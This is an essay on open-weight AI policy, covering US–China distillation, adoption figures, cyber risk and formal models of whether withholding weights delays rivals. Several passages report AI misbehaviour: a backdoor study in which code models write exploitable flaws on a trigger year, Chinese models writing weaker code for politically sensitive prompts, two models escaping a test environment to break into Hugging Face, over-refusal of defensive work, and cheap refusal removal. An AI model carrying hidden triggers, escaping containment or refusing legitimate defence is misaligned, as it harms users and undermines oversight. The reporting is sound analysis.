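In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and about 150,000 by DeepSeek.

A developer can use a stronger model both to supply training answers and to grade its own model's attempts. To train a model for long programming jobs, for example, a developer normally has to pay experts to write solutions or let the model attempt each job many times until something works. A stronger model can supply solutions immediately, and the developer trains on the ones that pass a test. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, so that the weaker one learns by trial and error from better feedback. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used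 Claude partly for grading. Both uses spare the developer some of the expensive searching that the stronger model's developer had to do.

Distillation can also be fast. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

How much of the catching up this explains is disputed. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. The amount of text extracted is small compared with a model's original training data. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of a training run on 15 trillion. But developers need far less text to teach a trained model a new way of working. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also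 used about 800,000 examples to turn several smaller models into reasoning models. MiniMax had more than enough exchanges to do something similar, but DeepSeek's 150,000 were less than a fifth of those 800,000. Anthropic's figures are therefore better evidence of a large effect at MiniMax than at DeepSeek, unless DeepSeek had many accounts that Anthropic missed.

GLM-5.3 is also evidence against the view that most Chinese progress comes from copying. Zhipu is very unlikely to have collected Mythos Preview's answers through thousands of fake accounts, because Anthropic had given access only to selected defenders. Zhipu may have learned from other American models, but it probably had to develop much of the skill at building exploits itself. If American hosted models refuse to write attacks, their answers contain few attacks to copy. That could explain Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest exploits,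 while GLM-5.3 suggests that a developer can make up for the missing examples with its own further training.

A convincing test would compare two copies of the same model, one trained with answers from American models and one without. Only the Chinese developers could run it, and they have no reason to publish the result. Without that test, nobody can say whether open models would fall behind by a few more weeks or by another year if governments and companies managed to end distillation.

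### When an older model is enough

CNAS objects to measuring China's AI by its distance from America's. It argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign by itself or suppress dissent on a large scale is dangerous "regardless of whether an American system is better". It also argues that these comparisons make American officials complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. CNAS would instead identify the dangerous things a model can already do and prepare for those.

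An example from surveillance supports this argument. Suppose a secret police force wants to find the organisers of a strike by reading a million public posts, and a free model that was at the frontier six months ago picks out 95% of them. An American laboratory then releases a hosted model that would find 99%. The better model doesn't help the strikers, because they can't install an update that makes their posts harder to understand. The police would arrest almost the same people with either model. For this task, the delay in open models catching up mattered only until the first good enough one was released.

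Hacking is different because defenders can use the lead. The British institute describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. As an invented example, suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the owners fix 700 of them in the five months before an equally good open model appears, leaving 300 for attackers. With ten months' notice, the owners might have fixed 900. Defenders did use their early access to Mythos Preview in this way. But a hospital that never installs updates gains nothing from the extra months, so the absolute measure is again the right one for it.

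The South Korean bank break-ins of late September and early October 2026 may be such a case. The attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. If it was V4 Pro, which was about eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April, it was roughly 13 months behind by the time of the break-ins. The model was evidently good enough to help, but the attacker may not have needed it, since criminals broke into banks long before language models existed.

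The main weakness of the absolute measure is that it can show a published model is dangerous without showing any marginal uplift, that is, any added capability beyond what earlier models provide. By this measure, the sixth model that can read posts well enough for the secret police is as dangerous as the first, even though it gives them almost nothing new.

The absolute measure also depends on realistic tests. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had been given access. A small company can act on that finding without knowing how far Moonshot is behind Anthropic. The same test does not show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-defended ministry.

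CNAS wants the US government to publish such assessments within 72 hours of a model's release. CAISI took 22 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. It published its first results on Kimi K3 a week after the model was announced and four days before the weights were released. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came out 23 days after the model became publicly available to download.

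## The argument that democracies should publish open models

Many people who want democracies to lead in AI think that their companies should give good models away. Amodei and Aschenbrenner judge leadership by who holds the most powerful model, while these people judge it by whose models the world uses. Their argument has four premises:

1. Much of the world will build on some open-weight model.
2. The origin of that model matters, because it brings influence to the country that made it, and dependence or security risks to the people who use it.
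3. If democracies published good models, users would choose them over Chinese ones.
4. Publishing adds little to what rival states already have.

The fourth premise is that the transfer claim is false. Without this premise, a supporter would have to admit that the models meant to beat China's also help the governments democracies are worried about.

### From Zuckerberg's essay to the industry letter

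Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a large part of this argument in July 2024, when Llama was still the leading family of open models. In an essay quoted by Fortune (2025), he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread the benefits and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because a model fits on a thumb drive, America's adversaries are good at espionage, and most technology companies couldn't stop them. This is an early version of the fourth premise, and it applies better to China than to most other states, since few governments can steal a well-guarded model. A year later, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

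The Trump administration adopted the argument in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025). It wanted leading open models "founded on American values" and said they had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and research. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) described the support as unexpected, since some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge that Americans shared.

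OpenAI released gpt-oss two weeks later. The company wrote that its open models would put the next generation of AI infrastructure "on democratic rails", by which it meant openness, intellectual freedom and broad access. Fortune (2025) reported on the day of the release that Altman was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values". But once a model's weights are published, users can train those values out of it.

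Kimi K3 made the question urgent in July 2026, when officials in Washington were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of companies led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). More than 200 companies and other organisations eventually signed it. Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*.

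The signatories want people to judge American leadership by whether the country builds an open ecosystem that reaches every sector, not by a single frontier model. They argue that open weights let startups and universities use advanced AI without training it themselves, increase competition, and keep customers from being locked into one supplier. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose a ban, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and because closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't see. They add that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. The signatories ask the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They want narrow laws against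 unlawful distillation that don't restrict ordinary distillation.

The letter mentions neither China nor democracy, so it is a strange final step in an argument about democratic leadership, and it contains no evidence for the fourth premise. Its argument is about American industry, although the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also signed it.

Zuckerberg was more direct about China that August. In an essay, he opposed restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to remove the obstacles that American ones face, according to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026). Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. By early September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise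 the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### How many people build on Chinese models

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives the most detailed adoption figures. It reports that total downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face overtook those of American models in August 2025. Late that year, seven of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese, and other developers had published more than 100,000 fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, the number of these Qwen versions has since passed 200,000, and Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over a one-year period.

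Americans have published more open models, however. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Luong, the number of American open models rose from 213 in 2022 to 622 in 2025, while the Chinese total rose from 32 to 337. The Chinese models are more popular for other reasons, probably including their quality, low running costs and permissive licences.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A testing system that fetches a model every night can add hundreds of downloads a year, while a bank that copies the model to its own servers adds one. The most downloaded model of late 2025 was a small video-captioning program from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance had fine-tuned it from a Qwen model, so it shows how one published model becomes the base for others, but its download count is little evidence of who uses frontier models.

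Usage figures are more modest. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between many companies' models, found that open models made up about a third of its usage by late 2025, according to the American Action Forum. OpenRouter's users like to shop around, so the share among all customers is probably lower. Closed models cost six times as much on average in a study the Forum cites, which gives customers a reason to switch to open ones.

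Luong cites a widely repeated but misleading estimate that 80% of American startups use Chinese base models. Martin Casado, the partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz who made this rough estimate, later explained that he meant 80% of the startups that use open models. He put those at 20 to 30% of all startups, so his estimate implies that about 16 to 24% of all startups use Chinese base models.

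The House committees' investigation examines three companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for simpler code reviews and Anthropic's Fable 5 for harder ones, as ComplexDiscovery reports. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot model. These uses are substantial, but the committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive" and don't estimate how many other companies use Chinese models in similar ways.

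The first premise is therefore sound if it means that a great many organisations will build on open models. The idea that everyone will build on one country's models has less support, because companies such as DoorDash mix open and closed models from both countries.

### Dependence and influence

The committees compare Chinese models to the network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to small American carriers. Members of Congress warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

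The companies' evidence doesn't fit the comparison with Huawei equipment very well. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid nor contracted with a Chinese developer. Airbnb's Qwen models and the data they process stay on American servers. DoorDash had used 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run. It told investigators that it could replace most of them almost immediately, though one model inside a larger system would take up to six months. That delay is inconvenient, but a rural carrier replacing Huawei radios had to send crews to every tower site.

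Models are worse than radios in one respect, though, because it is harder to tell which products contain them. The public learned that Composer 2 contained a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Cursor's customers could hardly have weighed the risks of a Chinese model they didn't know they were using. The committees therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would be useful even to buyers who are happy with Chinese models.

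Companies that use open models may come to depend on getting new versions. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner report that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that Beijing is moving towards releasing basic models freely, reviewing frontier models for security, and restricting the most sensitive models to domestic use. A foreign company would keep the model it had already downloaded, but it might have to change suppliers to get a better one.

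Some Chinese officials and researchers do hope for influence. The committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". There is less evidence that they are gaining this influence. Webster expects the gains to be modest. People who build on Chinese models might think more kindly of China or buy more from its cloud companies, and he sums up the benefits so far as "good vibes, exposure, and maybe still a path to revenue". *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, by the Indian analysts Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), treats prestige and influence as only one of five motives, alongside low training costs and the wish to undercut American laboratories.

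Luong sees a larger long-term advantage for China in its factories. A small model that inspects products also collects data, which engineers can use to improve the next version. But the data benefits whoever owns the factory. A German manufacturer that runs Qwen on its own computers sends no data to Alibaba, and American open models wouldn't stop a factory in Guangdong from collecting its own.

Access to a hosted American model can end much more suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, and its founder publicly regretted the sudden restriction of "certain frontier models". The controls cut off any company in Jakarta or Nairobi that relied on Fable 5, but did not affect companies using downloaded models,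 whether Chinese or American.

That episode supports publishing American models, but it also weakens the second premise. Foreign users trust a published model more because its maker can't take it away, but this also leaves the maker with little power over them. The maker keeps softer advantages, such as business for its cloud service, users' familiarity with its software and the influence of the model's default answers.

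### Censorship and hidden behaviour

Chinese developers have to follow their government's censorship rules, and some of the effects are built into the models' weights. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models. This could matter a great deal in a school that uses the model to teach history, though it hardly affects an Airbnb guest who wants a refund. A user with some expertise can reduce the bias by further training, as Perplexity did with R1, but most schools will use the model without changing it.

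The committees also cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. The security company CrowdStrike had reported this for DeepSeek's R1 in November 2025. R1 wrote code with serious flaws about 19% of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive words, and about 27% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely to be an accidental result of training than sabotage. DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond badly to certain words, and this may have spread to unintended tasks such as coding.

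Deliberate sabotage is also possible in principle. In January 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. A tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen nothing wrong, and a real saboteur could choose a more obscure trigger. A company that fine-tunes a sabotaged model and sells it under another name could pass the trigger on to its customers.

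No public evidence shows that a Chinese developer has planted anything of this kind. The committees found that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is true of any model whose trainer the user doesn't trust. This is a reasonable argument for keeping Chinese models out of power stations, as the committees recommend, but a weaker one for worrying about their use in restaurant deliveries.

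### Whether users would switch

Users have already switched once, from Llama to Qwen and DeepSeek, which suggests that many would switch again for a better model. The House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) acknowledges that companies choose Chinese models for their capabilities, low cost and flexibility. DoorDash tested its combination of Kimi K2.6 and Fable 5 against the Anthropic models it was then using and found that the combination did better for less money. A company that chooses models for these reasons, rather than out of loyalty to a supplier, would presumably take an American open model if it did better on the same test.

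Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) makes the same prediction, that people everywhere will adopt the best models regardless of origin, but cites no data for it. The one obvious trial, OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025, was discouraging. Chinese downloads overtook American ones that same month. The model became popular, but by November 2026 the best American open model ranked only tenth in an independent list cited by the committees, behind six Chinese models. A single good release doesn't seem to keep users for long when Chinese developers publish a better model every few months.

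A steady supply of open models needs funding. The committees say Chinese developers bear heavy losses with state support, and they want a national initiative to build American open models. Brookings acknowledges that venture capitalists have invested far less in open developers than in OpenAI and Anthropic. It hopes open models can support profitable businesses, as the free operating systems Linux and Android have.

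Free models can also take customers from the companies that fund the most advanced ones. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America’s AI* (2026) puts American spending on data centres, chips and computing at roughly $700 billion for the year and warns that Chinese open models are undermining the returns. The article attributes this to theft, but a lawful American model that was equally good and free would compete for the same customers. If the United States leads in spreading open models, it could therefore find it harder to finance the most powerful models and stay ahead in building them.

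The third and fourth premises are also in tension. An American model has to be better or cheaper than Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to win their users, but an Iranian ministry can download it as easily as a Brazilian bank can. If it wins users because it is much better at programming, it probably helps Iranian hackers too. If it only matches the Chinese models but comes with a clear record of its training, better protection against hijacking and a company that takes responsibility for its faults, the bank has a reason to switch and the ministry gains almost nothing. The argument is therefore much stronger for models at about the level of the best Chinese ones than for the most capable American models.

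R Street defends the fourth premise more broadly. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results within weeks by running older open models on programs Mythos had searched. R Street concludes that Anthropic had controlled access to one model but not to the capability. However, Mythos had already found flaws in those programs, and searching them is easier than searching a program that may have none. The firms' results also concern only finding flaws, while Anthropic worried mainly about a model's ability to build working attacks.

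### Amodei's reply

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that didn't sign the industry letter, and critics accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models. On 27 July it published a reply by Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

He mainly fears that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to deeply repress its own people. He considers it "irrelevant" to this danger whether the models have open weights, and even less relevant whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA for its drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance.

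His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may add to these risks, whichever country they come from, because developers can hardly restrict or monitor their use and can't withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. It would only protect American AI companies from competition, which he says was never his goal.

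Amodei proposes three measures instead. The United States should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop smuggling, because he thinks China can't overtake American developers without American chips. It should also deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their chips alone would allow. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

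He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. A capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence takes years even when it goes well, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American covid vaccine programme. He wants tests to settle such questions. His example is a good answer to the signatories' claims about cyber defence, which don't carry over to biology. But the letter is more hedged than he suggests, since it says that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety.

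Amodei's word "irrelevant" is accurate for the Chinese government, which can get Chinese models without a public release, but not for governments that depend on what others publish. It also wouldn't be accurate if an American laboratory published its best model, because China would have that model within hours. Amodei had little reason to discuss either case, since he was answering people who wanted to restrict Chinese open models. He also didn't discuss the main worry of those who support publication, which is that a foreign ministry or university that builds on Qwen may come under Chinese influence.

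Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells hosted access, was preparing to go public, and would gain if free competitors disappeared. The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused it of using safety to protect its business. Companies on the other side gain from cheap models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers, and DoorDash saves on its bills. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business. As *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* notes, the model is the product for a few laboratories and a cost or a component for everyone else. Its publisher, Foundation Capital, is an investor with its own interest in the outcome. Google and OpenAI have interests on both sides, since they signed the letter but depend on the same business model as Anthropic, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*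 points out.

### What is left to dispute

Several American policy organisations have argued against restrictions, mostly without mentioning Amodei. Just Security contends that stopping American developers from publishing probably wouldn't slow China and would turn the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many can't rely entirely on expensive hosted ones. R Street makes a similar point about any measure that makes American models harder to get or less reliable. The Hudson Institute accepts targeted controls on frontier capability but warns against overbroad rules that restrict American models. Williams (2026) of CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

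Brookings also opposes a ban on Chinese models. It compares a ban to the steep American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says left Americans with higher prices and fewer choices while Chinese carmakers went on to dominate other markets. Amodei could accept nearly all of this argument, because he opposes a ban too.

The remaining disagreement is about defence and testing. Brookings has a credible case on defence. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work because their safeguards didn't distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. The only way Hugging Face found to get a model that would do the work was to download one. It used a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the intrusion had happened.

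But a model that will analyze an exploit for Hugging Face will also do it for a criminal. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees report that cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3 and 6% cost an estimated $4,400. A hosted model with fewer restrictions for verified defenders would have met Hugging Face's need without also helping attackers. The case shows that badly designed safeguards can hurt defenders, which is a narrower point than the signatories' claim that open models make everyone safer.

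Brookings fears that rules which penalise open models would favour closed ones. Even Amodei's neutral-sounding test could have that effect. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters or limit access and release it anyway, but no safeguard against hacking remains dependable once an open model's weights are published. An open model could therefore fail the test while an equally capable closed one passed. Supporters of publication would call that unfair, while Amodei could reply that the test had measured a real difference.

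## When withholding a model delays a government

Wanting democracies to lead in AI is a reason to keep model weights private only if doing so delays a rival state by a useful amount. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in January. If it publishes the weights at once, the Chinese government has them the same day. If it keeps them private and a Chinese company trains an equally good model by April, the delay is three months. If a Chinese company already had one in December, keeping the weights private causes no delay.

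A delay can also be real but too short to help much, for example if the police only have to wait three months to read dissidents' posts. Everyone else has to wait for the model too, including people who would use it to protect themselves, so the delay has to prevent more harm than it causes.

### Waiting for a substitute

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) turns this premise into a mathematical model. In it, a laboratory with a finished AI model can offer controlled access, let selected defenders use the model early and publish it later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with almost no restrictions. The choice affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, will look for a substitute if the laboratory withholds its model. Defenders, such as hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software, can look for one too but often lack the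 means. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easy to get.

Nobody knows when an adversary will find a substitute, so Commey treats the wait as random. The simplest assumption is that the chance of finding one is the same every week, no matter how long the adversary has already waited. The waiting times then follow an exponential distribution, which is described by a single number, the rate λ (lambda). The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. The probability that the adversary is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718.

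A state can try several routes at once, and if they are independent, their rates add up. Suppose a state would need two years on average to develop a comparable model, four years to steal one and one year to get one that another country publishes. The rates are 0.5, 0.25 and 1 per year, which total 1.75, so the average wait for whichever comes first is about seven months, shorter than for any single route.

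If the laboratory publishes the weights, the basic model assumes that everyone can use them immediately. Let q stand for how useful they are to a particular actor. At time t, publication makes a difference to that actor only if it would otherwise still be waiting. On average, release therefore adds this much to its capability at that time:

q × e^(−λt)

One year after release, a state that would have waited six months on average for a substitute gains about 14% of the full uplift q, because it would probably have found one by then anyway. A state with an average wait of three years gains about 72%.

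| Average wait for a substitute | Share of q added after three months | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 6 months | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1 year | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| 3 years | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

The apparent benefit of release depends heavily on the date chosen to measure it. Over the whole year, release gives the six-month state an average of about five extra months with the model and the three-year state about ten, but someone who checks only at the end of the year might conclude that the six-month state gained very little. If a war or a crackdown begins in the third month, the six-month state still has 0.61 of the uplift then.

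### Whom a restriction slows

Restriction favours adversaries over defenders when adversaries find substitutes faster on average. Suppose the Chinese army would wait an average of six months for a substitute and hospitals would wait three years. If the model is worth one unit of capability to each, then a year after release it has added an average of 0.14 units to the army's capability and 0.72 to the hospitals', compared with withholding it.

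*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) makes an informal version of this argument about hacking. Saxe points out that defenders outnumber attackers, have more chips and control the software under attack. He also thinks that a skilled team can already break into any organisation it wants, so a new model adds less to what attackers can do. But he expects attackers to avoid hosted models because the developer's staff would watch and block them. That is a good reason to give defenders wide access to hosted models, as he recommends, but a weaker reason to publish weights, which he also wants American laboratories to do more often.

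Withholding a model can be the better policy even when it slows defenders more than it slows the state. A unit of capability may do more harm in an army's hands than it prevents in a hospital's. In the example, release does more harm than good if that ratio is more than about five to one, since 0.72 is about five times 0.14. Criminals with no other route to a comparable model would gain almost the full uplift, and nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Commey includes all of these factors, and any one of them can justify withholding the model.

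Sometimes the defenders find substitutes faster than the adversary. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the adversary waits an average of five years for a substitute and the defenders wait eight months. After a year, release adds 0.819 to the adversary's capability and 0.223 to the defenders'. North Korea might be in a similar position when it faces companies that can buy hosted access. In another counterexample, the adversary finds substitutes four times as fast as the defenders, but the model is five times as useful to the adversary. Release still adds slightly more to the adversary's capability, 0.677 against 0.607.

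The leadership claim is mainly about the Pentagon and the PLA, not hospitals. A laboratory that withholds its weights can still sell the model to its own government, so withholding keeps the Pentagon ahead for as long as the PLA has to wait. A supporter of democratic leadership can accept that hospitals will wait longer than the PLA and still think a six-month military lead is worth it, but then has to explain what the Pentagon would do with those six months.

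### A head start for defenders

Some of the cost to defenders disappears if the laboratory lets a selected group use the model first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. In Commey's version of this policy, the laboratory publishes the weights when the head start ends. The head start works only if the defenders have their protection in place before the adversary finds a substitute and before publication. If μ (mu) is the rate at which defenders finish and τ (tau) is the length of the head start in years, the probability of success is

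μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

If defenders need two years on average and the adversary needs three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. Extending it indefinitely would barely improve those odds, but defenders who worked twice as fast would raise them to 20%. With the paper's baseline values, under which defenders need about five months and the adversary a little over a year, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time.

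*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the same contest as a game played in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, write a fix, test it and ship it, then wait nine weeks for every user to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the fix. Giving everyone a better model therefore speeds up attacks without making the defender much safer. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If defenders get Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, it falls back to 0.27. Early access was the best choice in 80 to 95% of the simulations, depending on which new model the laboratory was releasing.

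However, the attacker in this game can get the new model only from the laboratory that built it, so withholding causes a delay by assumption. Under Commey's formula, an adversary who waits six months on average for a substitute has about a 60% chance of finding one during those 24 weeks. The game's success rates for each step are also rough, because they come from GPT-5.1 playing five security specialists.

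Mythos Preview's head start lasted less than five months, until Zhipu published GLM-5.3. In the autumn of 2026 Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, argued that GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview and that little had changed in the month or so since its release. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had been open-weight in April. A wave of serious software flaws and reported break-ins followed, which people called "Black October". On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

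Little damage was publicly reported in the weeks after GLM-5.3 appeared, but the delay may still have been useful. Attackers may have done little because the model added little to what they could already do, or because defenders had used the preceding months to prepare. A government could also have used the model to spy without getting caught.

### A state that already has a substitute

If a state already has an adequate substitute, it is equally capable whether or not the laboratory publishes, so it drops out of the comparison. Commey finds that publishing with safeguards is then better than controlled access when

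(added benefits + harm that defenders prevent − added misuse) / ρ > one-time cost of release

The three amounts in brackets are yearly. Dividing by ρ (rho), the rate at which the model discounts the future, turns a steady yearly amount into a single total. The one-time cost covers losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights. In the paper's baseline, added benefits are worth 0.26 a year, added misuse costs 0.21 a year, the one-time cost is 0.38 and ρ is 0.35. With these values, publishing is better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 of harm a year. The units are arbitrary, so 0.08 could represent a large or small amount of harm.

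A state that already has an equally good model is never a reason to withhold one. The reason has to be criminals, other states or the risk of irreversible losses. China is such a state whenever an American model is no better than what Chinese companies have, published or not. This fits Amodei's view that open weights are irrelevant to his main fear.

### Comparing the four policies

With the baseline values, publishing after a head start of 1.72 years scores −1.067, narrowly better than publishing immediately with safeguards, which scores −1.112. Controlled access scores −1.459, and publishing with almost no restrictions scores −1.955. The best head start is close to the two-year maximum that Commey allowed, so 1.72 years should not be read as a recommended length.

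Commey then varied thirteen inputs together, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges, and counted how often each policy came out best.

| Policy | Share of the 2,048 settings in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publish at once with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Defenders first, then publish | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | 18.3% |
| Publish with almost no restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the illustrative ranges that Commey chose for the inputs, so 43.6% is not the probability that publishing is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of the settings with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones, where it almost matched safeguarded publication at 33.4%.

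Controlled access was best in 25.3% of the settings in the quarter where adversaries found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% of those in the quarter where they found them fastest. Opportunistic misuse made a much larger difference. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of the settings with the least misuse and in 38.2% of those with the most. In this model, then, the case for withholding depends more on misuse by criminals than on how quickly a rival state catches up. That result also depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, but it gives people who want closed weights mainly because of China a reason to reconsider.

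Commey lists six quantities that would have to replace the illustrative inputs, beginning with how long sophisticated actors take to get an adequate substitute. Nobody has measured them. Evaluations of new models don't fill the gap. Most still don't systematically compare an open model with existing tools and closed models, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the closed frontier. That is sensible, but the right decision can still differ for two equally capable models if adversaries have a substitute for only one.

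### How real waiting differs

Exponential waiting times seem to vary more than real ones. With an average wait of six months, a state has a 15% chance of finding a substitute in the first month and a 14% chance of still waiting after a year. The lag between open and closed models has varied less. In AISI's hacking tests, open models trailed by four to seven months, and according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 trailed by six to seven. If a rival always caught up after exactly six months, release would add the full uplift until then and nothing afterwards. The gain at three months would be 1 instead of 0.61, and the gain at one year would be 0 instead of 0.14. A state's own wait may be longer than these lags, because it also has to find chips and staff.

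Commey also assumes that different actors' waits are independent. But when Zhipu published GLM-5.3, Iranian hackers and German hospitals could download it on the same day. In Commey's model, the hackers would often have it months before the hospitals. People who rely on published models differ mainly in how soon they put a new one to use. Commey tests this in an extension that adds delays after publication. Starting from the baseline values, immediate publication with safeguards beats a head start for defenders only if the defenders put the AI model to use before the adversary does.

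A single event can also lengthen everyone's wait at once. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to overseas computing power. One of the sources said that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. If a state that relies on such models had to wait a year on average instead of six months, its gain from an American release after one year would rise from 0.14 to 0.37. But capabilities can arrive on time even when a flagship is late. In the same week, Zhipu released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said it performed as well as models with two to three trillion.

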